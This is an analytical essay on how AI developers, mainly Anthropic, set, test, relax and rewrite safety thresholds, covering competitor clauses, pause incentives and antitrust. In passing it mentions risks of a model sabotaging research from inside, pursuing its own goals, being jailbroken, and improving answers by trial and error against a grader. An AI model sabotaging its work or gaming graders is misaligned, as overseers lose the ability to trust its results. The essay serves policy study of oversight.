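Even if a developer keeps the test and the cut-off, it can still affect the outcome through decisions that look like technical details.

| Choice | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Most of the experts who probed Mythos 5.1 for biological risks used an earlier version without safeguards | Anthropic suspects that this version had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the released one |
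| Elicitation | Standard or experimental scaffold for Opus 4.6 | Code runs 190 or 427 times faster |
| Scoring | Average or best of eight runs when Mythos 5.1 predicted the properties of RNA | The average passed the 90th percentile of human participants, and one run beat the best human |
| Which questions count | 42 hard programming problems in May 2025, 45 in February 2026 | Half marks rose from 21 to 22.5, and Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 |
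| Starting point for a trend | Three possible dates for the start of faster progress, in April 2026 | Progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before |

None of these examples shows that Anthropic chose the convenient option. For RNA, it had already specified that the average would count, so one exceptionally good run did not take the model past the higher of its two benchmarks. Opus 4.6 might have stayed below 50% on the 42 older problems, because some of its successes may have been on newer ones. For the trend, Anthropic published the whole range and attributed the faster progress to human research rather than AI, so its conclusion did not depend on the starting point. But each of these choices could have decided a close case, and a developer that has seen the results knows which option would suit it.

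Anthropic had not specified how many positive answers would matter in its staff survey on Opus 4.6. At first, two of the 16 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher in their field, and three more thought it probably could after three months' work on the surrounding software. Anthropic contacted all five because several of these answers were inconsistent with the rest of what the respondents had written. Each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

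Checking odd answers is good practice, but Anthropic described follow-up conversations only with the people who had answered yes. A check of this kind can only lower the count, because if any of the other 11 had also misunderstood the question, their answers would have stayed the same. The next survey, on Mythos Preview, gave similar first answers. One of 18 people thought Anthropic already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four saw an even chance of one within three months. Anthropic did not follow up this time, although it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. Much of the apparent rise from zero in the published totals therefore came from following up on the earlier survey but not this one.

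### Ten chances to pass

If a dangerous model has a probability a of passing a test by luck, and the developer has k independent chances to get a pass, the probability of at least one wrong pass is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

With ten chances of 5 percent each, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

| Number of chances | A dangerous model passes at least once | A harmless model passes every time |
|---|---|---|
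| 1 | 5 percent | 95 percent |
| 3 | 14 percent | 86 percent |
| 5 | 23 percent | 77 percent |
| 10 | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| 20 | 64 percent | 36 percent |

*The last column assumes that a harmless model has a 95 percent chance of passing each time.*

A developer can easily accumulate this many chances. Three saved versions of a model, two scaffolds and two scoring methods make 12 combinations. These would not be independent, because they share the same questions and much of the same model, so the probability of a wrong pass is between the 5 percent for one chance and the figure for 12 independent ones. The developer doesn't have to try every combination to get extra chances. It gives itself a second chance if it sees a worrying score and finds a sincere reason to prefer another scaffold, but would not have looked for that reason after a reassuring score.

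A developer can correct for this by making each analysis harder to pass. If each of ten analyses has only a 0.5 percent probability of a wrong pass, the probability of at least one wrong pass is 4.9 percent. This correction requires a larger test, or produces more false alarms from a test of the same size.

A developer can also base its decision on the most worrying result. Anthropic does this with saved versions of a model, using the highest score among them. This removes the temptation to pick a weak version, but it makes false alarms more likely. A harmless model that has to pass ten times fails at least once in 40 percent of cases (last column of the table). The highest score also tends to rise with the number of versions tested, which makes it harder to compare one model with the next.

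### What registration changed in medicine

Medical researchers used to have similar freedom. A heart drug trial might measure deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and time in hospital, and the researchers could decide afterwards which was the main outcome. Registration requires them to name the main outcome in a public register before the results arrive.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They split the trials at the year 2000, when the public register ClinicalTrials.gov opened and advance registration became the rule for trials of this kind. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before then (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8 percent).

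Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the researchers had been free to make one of those the main outcome after seeing the results, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56 percent) could have reported success, almost exactly the earlier rate.

Other things also changed around 2000. For example, ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. Kaplan and Irvin found that the fall wasn't explained by industry sponsorship or by whether the new treatment was compared with a placebo or an active treatment, but a before-and-after study can't isolate the effect of registration. Registration probably accounts for part of the drop, but it is hard to say how much.

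Registering outcomes in advance doesn't ensure that researchers report them. In *COMPare*, Ben Goldacre, Henry Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks against the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. On average, the published articles correctly reported 76 percent of the main outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and each added about five new outcomes without declaring them. The team found discrepancies serious enough for a letter of correction in 58 of the trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters.

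These researchers had written down their plans, and the journals had endorsed guidelines against undeclared changes, but hardly anyone was comparing the plans with the articles. Registration therefore helps most when somebody routinely makes that comparison and can get a correction published. A law requiring developers to follow their published plans would have the same problem if nobody made the comparison, or if the plans didn't name the tests.

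AI developers already use some of the language of registration. For a trial of Opus 4.6 in creative biology, Anthropic "pre-registered" two conditions for concern: a significant difference between the group with the model and the group with only the internet, and at least some participants succeeding fully. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the experts judged no plan highly creative or likely to succeed, so the trial did not meet the second condition. Without the advance plan, critics could have accused Anthropic of inventing that condition to explain away the higher scores. But readers who first see the plan and the results in the same document have to trust that the plan came first.

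Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that before training a model, developers share its expected capability, whether it is likely to approach a risk threshold, which internal and external teams will test it, and how many weeks those teams will have. At release, others could check whether the company did what it had announced. Belfield expects objections that this would reveal commercial secrets or help attackers, and suggests giving the sensitive details only to governments. The extra work should be small, since a company planning an expensive training run already has most of this information.

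### Rules for replacing a test

A developer that expects to replace its tests can write the rules for doing so in advance. It can start by giving each test a version number that changes whenever the questions, software, scaffold, number of attempts or scoring method change. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered a bug that had limited how much text some models could take in during its AI research tests. It fixed the bug, retested Opus 4.6 and published the updated scores, which did not alter its earlier decisions. With version numbers, readers could easily see which scores they could compare.

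When test questions are too dangerous to publish, a developer can still prove that it settled them in advance. Before testing, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing the questions and scoring rules. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file would almost certainly change the code. An auditor who later receives the file can recompute the hash and confirm that the file hasn't been edited.

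The developer can convert the old cut-off to the new test by running both tests on the same models. Suppose three earlier models scored 20, 35 and 50 percent on the old test, and they score 5, 15 and 25 percent on a harder one. If the old cut-off was 50 percent, the equivalent on the new test is about 25 percent. The developer has to do this before the old test saturates, because once every model it still runs scores 98 or 99 percent, it can't tell which new score corresponds to the old cut-off.

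Anthropic has followed this approach in some of its biological tests. It reported results from both the old and new software for its virology questions with images. It also found better ways to score the RNA task, but it applied its benchmarks to the original scores and reported the new ones only as background. This let Anthropic keep its earlier commitment while it learned how the new measures performed.

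Most importantly, a developer could commit to treating a threshold as crossed once a model passes the last test that could have ruled it out, until a harder test is ready and its cut-off has been published. The developer would then have a reason to build the next test early, because the threshold would count as crossed until that test was ready. Without this rule, a developer with no working test is free to rely on its general impression. Anthropic promised sabotage reports for models stronger than Opus 4.5 for a similar reason, as it did not want compliance to depend on difficult and subjective assessments of capability.

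Outsiders can help by keeping tests that the developer never sees. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of visual puzzles, tests models on a private set. Opus 4.6 scored 94 percent on the first edition and 69 percent on the harder second edition. Anthropic had used the first edition's public puzzles in training but had done no specific training for the second. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, gave Anthropic a task on unpublished virus shells. The model could submit its predictions only once per run, which prevented it from improving them by trial and error against the grader.

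Private tests also become less useful over time, as the 94 percent shows. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the tester has to send the questions there, and needs an assurance that the developer won't record them and use them for training. Whoever keeps the test could reduce the damage from a leak by holding several equivalent sets of questions and retiring each one after a fixed number of uses.

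Where no good test exists, a developer can at least fix in advance how it will gather opinions. For a staff survey, it could specify who will answer, how the questions will be worded, how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold, and that any follow-up will include everyone surveyed. For an affirmative case, in which the developer argues from all the available evidence, it could first publish a dated list of the evidence it will include. It could still add evidence later, but readers would know which items it added after seeing the results.

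## Competitive pressure and the clauses that allow relaxation

Even after a developer has named its test, fixed the cut-off and obtained a clear result, it may still be reluctant to hold a model back while a rival releases a similar one. Several safety frameworks therefore contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer change its requirements in response to what other developers do. Such a clause can weaken a release rule or make it more durable, depending on what triggers it and how much developers can find out about one another.

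### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model above a ceiling, and neither has its safeguards ready. Each can hold its model back or release it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both release, so both prefer mutual restraint. But A does better by releasing regardless of what B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by releasing instead of 3, and if B releases, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true of B, so both release.

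An unconditional promise to hold back puts the developer that makes it at a disadvantage. If developer A makes the promise and developer B believes it, B can get a payoff of 3 by also holding back or 4 by releasing. B releases, A gets nothing, and an unprotected model reaches the public anyway.

A conditional promise changes B's choice. Suppose A commits to hold back only as long as B does, and can see what B is doing. If B releases, A will too, so B now gets 3 by holding back and 1 by releasing.

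In practice A can't see so clearly. Let v be the chance that A notices in time if B secretly goes ahead, and f the chance that A wrongly concludes that B has gone ahead when it hasn't. If B cheats, it can expect v × 1 + (1 − v) × 4, or 4 − 3v. If B holds back, it gets 3, unless a false alarm leads A to release and leaves B with 0, so it can expect 3 − 3f. B does better by holding back if

3 − 3f > 4 − 3v, or equivalently v − f > 1/3.

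| Chance of detecting cheating (v) | Chance of a false alarm (f) | B's payoff for holding back | B's payoff for cheating | B's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0 | 3.0 | 1.3 | Hold back |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 2.7 | 2.5 | Hold back |
| 50 percent | 20 percent | 2.4 | 2.5 | Cheat |
| 20 percent | 0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | Cheat |

The one-third figure depends on the payoffs, but some minimum quality of verification is always necessary. That minimum is easy to reach for public releases, which everyone can see, but much harder to reach for models that a company trains and uses only internally. Facts that would reassure a rival may also help it catch up, which was Anthropic's reason for its redactions in METR's study of the company's research.

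Developers also meet the same rivals with every new generation of models, so they can punish cheating later. Let d be the chance, after each round, that there will be another on the same terms. If A responds to one breach by never holding back again, restraint is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + … to B, and cheating is worth 4 + d + d² + …. Restraint is worth more if d is above one third. In automated AI research, d may not be that high, because a single breach could give a developer a lead that the other never makes up.

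Even perfect verification doesn't guarantee restraint. If each developer will hold back only when the other does, and each expects the other to release, both will release. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training for six months. None did. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that no laboratory could be confident the others would follow. It also quotes a 2026 essay in which Anthropic wrote that it would "expect" to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. This is close to A's conditional promise, although an expectation is weaker than a commitment.

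The game's payoffs may also overstate how much rivals value mutual restraint. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies and led the writing of Anthropic's current one, argues that the prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit today's industry. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see another developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. In the game, this could mean that mutual restraint is worth only 0.5 to B, because it would keep B in second place. B would then prefer that both release, which is worth 1 to it, and A's conditional promise would have no effect even if A could watch everything B does.

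### What the clauses allow

METR's 2023 post introducing safety frameworks suggested a competitor clause with strict conditions, different from the clauses the companies wrote. Under METR's version, a developer could continue past its limits if the risk from others was unacceptably high and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

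| Clause | What triggers it | Who decides | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" whose reckless scaling is likely to cause "imminent global catastrophe" | Anthropic, after consulting governments | Its case for loosening the restrictions, as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes one of Anthropic's thresholds, or is "on track to imminently pass" it, without "equivalent" safeguards | Anthropic | The overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own; it must also press the US government to regulate |
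| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | That it is making the adjustment, and information showing that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No specific event; adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | Not stated | Nothing specific |

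Anthropic's 2024 change, which GovAI describes as a broadening, made the clause much easier to use. The 2023 version was for situations close to war. Under the 2024 version, an ordinary competitor with somewhat weaker filters could be enough to invoke the clause, and Anthropic could act on a forecast before the competitor had crossed any threshold.

OpenAI's clause is the most restrictive of the later three. OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, not just forecast it. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep them more protective than the rival's. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a rival at 60. OpenAI could drop to 61 but no further. If the rival had adopted the same clause, it couldn't respond by going lower, so the two wouldn't keep undercutting each other. But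 if the rival scored 5, OpenAI's only real constraint would be its own estimate of the added risk.

Google DeepMind's wording gives outsiders the least to check. No particular event triggers the clause, so an outsider who saw the company skip a safeguard couldn't tell whether it had broken its framework or used the flexibility it had reserved. In every developer's version, the company that would benefit from relaxing the rule also decides whether the conditions for doing so are met.

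### Anthropic's Appendix A

Before February 2026, GovAI explains, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from a lower level and promises more only if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the conditions. The first two rows apply only to "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

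| Situation | What Anthropic must know about rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead: it has a highly capable model or will have one imminently | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
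| General upleveling | "Strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promise as leader is the strictest, because it requires a delay even if nobody else is being careful. But it lasts only as long as the lead. If Anthropic were four months ahead and needed six months to contain the risk, the promise would lapse with two months of work still to do. It also applies only if there is clear evidence about what competitors are about to build, which they have good reason to hide. If the evidence is unclear, Anthropic is free to go ahead.

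The second row requires even more knowledge, since Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor with a comparable model. If there are five such competitors, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all five can is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Anthropic would still have to find out whether they can. If every developer adopted only this promise, each could wait for the others to become careful first.

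General upleveling is easier to apply because it concerns one safeguard at one company, and developers often publish their safety methods. It is also the weakest promise, since it doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything. GovAI still considers it valuable because it encourages companies to compete on safety, and hopes others will copy it.

None of the rows requires a delay when a close rival has a highly capable model and weak safeguards. Competitive pressure is strongest in this situation, and Anthropic has deliberately left itself free to proceed. Karnofsky says the appendix is meant to signal intentions, not to solve the coordination problem, and considers both its benefits and its drawbacks fairly small. He notes that it is hard to know a competitor's safeguards, or even its capabilities when its models are still in training or used only internally. A stronger promise, to pause unless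 there was positive evidence that competitors were behaving well, could commit Anthropic to a major sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea.

The three rows are worded the same in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. In April, the company added that the appendix doesn't stop it from acting cautiously in situations the rows don't cover, and that it would "strongly consider" pausing even then. This clarifies the appendix but doesn't commit Anthropic to anything more.

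A more important change may have come from outside the appendix. Anthropic intends its threshold for automated AI research to reflect its definition of a highly capable model, and in November it declared that threshold met based on what it expected from future models. The part of the first row about Anthropic's own capabilities is probably satisfied if those models are imminent, but the part about rivals probably isn't. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That view would be hard to reconcile with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

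### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic justifies this approach by arguing that if a careful developer stops, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

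Karnofsky adds that a lone pause could help the other companies raise money and recruit staff. He says it might also make a general slowdown harder to negotiate, because the leading company is in the best position to propose one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He believes this kind of influence works best when Anthropic is ahead, although he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field.

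One objection to the two-developer game is that it keeps B's payoffs the same whatever A does, while a real pause could change what others do. If a leading company gave up revenue because it thought its own model was dangerous, governments and rivals might take the danger more seriously. GovAI thinks a pause would have been a credible signal and could have prompted action on the collective problem. A report calling the risk unacceptable would not have the same effect if the company went ahead anyway.

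Karnofsky replies that the signal would probably fail because of a "grey zone", a period that may be long, in which a developer can neither show that its model is safe nor convince anyone else that it is dangerous. A company that paused in that period would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would have less credibility later. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone could describe them well enough in advance to commit to pausing.

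Events in September 2026 give both sides some support. On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day, but that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Rivals were more willing to endorse restraint than Karnofsky's description of the industry suggests, at least when they had to give up nothing, while the government reacted much as he had feared.

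Another objection is that every laboratory can use the argument. Felstead points out that each may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going, but they can't all be right. GovAI is concerned that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

Karnofsky responds that little would be lost, because he doesn't believe such a policy would make any leading company pause for long on its own. Anthropic's policy also requires it to explain such comparisons with competitors. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These requirements make the argument harder to use but don't test whether it is true. Anthropic would still be judging its own carefulness against that of companies whose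 internal practices it can't see.

A company that believes the real problem is collective action should press hard for rules that bind everyone. In early 2026, GovAI thought Anthropic was doing less of this than it should have by its own reasoning. Karnofsky answered, in part, that voluntary practices help prepare for regulation because regulators find it easier to require what companies already do. The objection has been somewhat weaker since November, when Amodei proposed a law with five elements, including a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves and measures to pace the industry as a whole.

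The argument against pausing alone is strongest for long pauses. According to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic decided on its own to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in such a close race, but it was clearly not ruinous. In the game, A loses everything if it holds back alone. In reality the loss grows with the length of the delay, and a company a few months ahead can absorb a short one. Anthropic could therefore have promised a limited delay, such as six weeks after each crossing, whatever its rivals did, and made only longer delays conditional. GovAI makes a similar point about other commitments that place little burden on a company, such as a minimum level of staffing for safety work.

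### When declaring a crossing is expensive

A competitor clause lets a developer relax a rule openly. A developer under competitive pressure can also avoid the rule by concluding that its model hasn't crossed the threshold.

Karnofsky describes how this looked from inside Anthropic. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models crossed the next thresholds for biological weapons and AI research. He saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have badly damaged the company and, in his view, done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic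 to make unreasonable decisions.

The incentive is easy to express with the quantities from earlier sections. Let q be the probability that the model is over the threshold, p the chance that others would recognise an undeclared crossing, L the loss this would bring, and C the cost of declaring. Leaving aside the value the developer itself puts on avoiding harm, it gains by declaring only if

q × p × L > C.

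With p at 30 percent and L at $500 million, the left-hand side is q × $150 million.

| What a declaration requires | C | Declaring pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A filter | $20 million | 13 percent |
| A short delay | $100 million | 67 percent |
| A longer delay | $200 million | Never |

*Invented figures.*

In the last row, the developer would lose by declaring that its model had crossed the threshold, even if it were certain of this. Stricter consequences can therefore weaken a rule if the developer decides whether they apply.

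This can happen without anyone lying if a developer checks unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones, as in the follow-up to Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6.

A competitor clause doesn't solve the problem. GovAI notes that if Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and relied on the clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Karnofsky also feared that using the clause would teach other developers to drop commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

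Anthropic's solution was to reduce C. Under the current policy, crossing the AI research threshold commits the company to security projects, monitoring and reports, but requires a delay only in the situations described in Appendix A. Anthropic's declaration in November is consistent with the inequality's prediction for a lower C, but it is only one case. The models had also become much more capable since February, and Anthropic had a separate reason to be frank in a document for investors.

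Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold does little to restrain its release if the declaration has few consequences. A developer could keep more of the restraint by increasing the consequences gradually, with a filter or short delay after an early crossing and a long pause only after a later one. Alternatively, it could let an outside body decide whether a model has crossed, since that body wouldn't bear the consequences of the decision.

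### Antitrust law

Developers that want to slow down together face a legal problem in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including those to limit output, as illegal without considering the justification. An agreement not to develop or release models looks much like an agreement to limit output.

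Safety may not be a defence even if a court does weigh benefits and harms. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause because the dangers of AI could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

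The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk. In between, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests the models and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. Felstead's main worry is that the features that would make a pause effective (commitment, notification, verification and penalties) would also help prove that the companies had an agreement.

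On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers brought such a case against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani reports their allegation that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly through the public exchange on 12 September, and that this would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. They don't object to companies slowing down individually or asking for an exemption. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Whether or not the case succeeds, it gives lawyers a reason to object when a company wants to announce that it will hold back if others do.

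Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies could start work without waiting for an exemption or legislation. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would grant the companies an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. In October, the administration regarded the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse but also suggests how to organise safety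 talks.

A broad antitrust exemption may not be necessary. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves the companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether such cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. Guidance could help companies exchange test results or agree on standards, but it would be less useful for an agreement to stop releasing models, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

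In the two-developer game, if mutual restraint carries an expected legal cost of a, each developer gets 3 − a from it instead of 3. Ignoring false alarms, B now holds back only if v, the chance of detection, is above (1 + a)/3. A legal cost of 1 raises the required chance from one third to two thirds, and at a cost of 2 even perfect verification isn't enough. The law does little to hinder a lone pause, which the companies consider futile, but is a much larger obstacle to a joint pause with the verification that would make it stable. Felstead writes that a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy.

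## Revising the commitment before it takes effect

A developer can usually amend its release rule without meeting any conditions, whereas a competitor clause lets it relax the rule under stated conditions. A developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold can therefore rewrite the threshold first and avoid breaking its policy.

### Who may change the rule

At Anthropic, the officers who apply the policy also propose changes to it, which the board approves. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog. The public may therefore not learn of a change until the day it takes effect. The February 2026 version has no clause on whether a change applies to models the company has already trained.

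OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a committee of OpenAI's board can review the leadership's decisions and that the board can reverse them. At Google DeepMind, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates, but the framework doesn't identify these bodies.

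A notice period would make amendment less useful as a way out. Take again the developer whose safeguards need 90 more days. Releasing at once is worth $200 million to it, and it values the avoided harm at $80 million. If it amends the rule first, it expects to lose 0.3 × $200 million, or $60 million, in reputation. Now suppose it has to give n days' notice, and that the gain and the harm both shrink in proportion to the time it still saves, x = (90 − n) ÷ 90. The rule holds if

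200x < 60 + 80x, or equivalently x < 0.5.

With no notice, this developer amends the rule and releases. With more than 45 days' notice, it does better to wait for its safeguards.

The right notice period also depends on how often a developer releases models. Anthropic published its system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 69 days apart. If it had announced a looser threshold with the first card and given 90 days' notice, the change would have taken effect too late to apply to either model. But a badly chosen threshold would also stay in force for those 90 days. A developer could let stricter rules apply immediately and delay only the looser ones, although some changes are stricter in one respect and looser in another.

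### What followed the lapses of 2024

When Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024, it disclosed four ways it had fallen short of that policy and explained what it had done about each.

| Lapse | Response |
|---|---|
| The latest tests finished three days late | Extended the interval between tests from three months to six |
| Staff replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy | Rewrote the ambiguous passage and promised to clarify such passages earlier in future |
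| Some tests lacked basic elicitation | Began to track these gaps systematically |
| Tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer | Replaced the figure with a more general requirement |

Anthropic judged that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk, which seems right. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it had to track compliance better. In two of the four cases, it loosened the requirement it had missed.

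Anthropic's better argument for doubling the interval between tests was that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. A three-day delay is a weak reason for the change. The company also added some constraints, including formal reports on capabilities and safeguards, internal critique of those reports, and advice from outside experts. In the same revision, it stopped requiring protection against distillation (training a new model on another model's answers) for models at its second safety level, because it considered those models not yet dangerous enough to need it.

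### Eight days before activation

In spring 2025, Anthropic changed its rules for the third safety level shortly before it first needed them. On 31 March, it recorded that it was dropping a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On 14 May, it excluded more kinds of insiders from the threats that the security standard had to cover. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4 and activated the standard.

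Anthropic defended the exclusion by arguing that a biological catastrophe would be likely only if many people had access to a model without filters, and that they were more likely to get this access through a jailbreak (prompting that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the model, so leaving them out hardly affected the risk. For AI research, the company was worried about a model sabotaging its work from the inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

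One gap in this reasoning is that an insider who stole the weights could publish them, giving many people a model without filters. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't depend on anything that happened in May 2025, so Anthropic could have made the change months earlier, before anyone knew which model would first need the standard. Because it waited until the week before the release, outsiders can't tell whether it had reconsidered the threat or found that it couldn't meet the old requirement in time.

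### The rewrite of February 2026

The third version of Anthropic's policy, of 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. GovAI compared it with the version before.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied commitment to pause if the company couldn't keep risks at an acceptable level | No general commitment; delays only in the situations listed in Appendix A |
| Higher safety levels | Required safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities | Planned safeguards for the next capability level only |
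| Protection against theft by states | The company's own requirement at a higher level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI research | Two thresholds: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically accelerating progress | One threshold: compressing two years of progress into one |
| Other dangers | Radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks under assessment | Sabotage by AI systems added, the others removed without explanation |

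Anthropic weakened its promises about models it had not yet built, but it kept the protections it already had in place, including the filters for biological and chemical weapons. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the channel for staff to report breaches, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its own procedures.

Two weeks before changing the AI research threshold, Anthropic conceded that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the entry-level threshold. The change removed that entry-level threshold and, with it, the duty to make an affirmative case about the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, so the duty never applied to later models.

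Anthropic replaced the old commitments with two kinds of document. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". Under the February policy, Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making one of these goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. This rule is useful, but the policy has no such rule for changes to its own thresholds.

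Anthropic also keeps the old wording of any goal that it completes or substantially changes. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched all the participants in its bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws). According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026. Readers can still see that Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" in succeeding, but they have to rely on its own comparison of the two methods. GovAI criticises Anthropic more generally for setting its own goals and judging its own progress.

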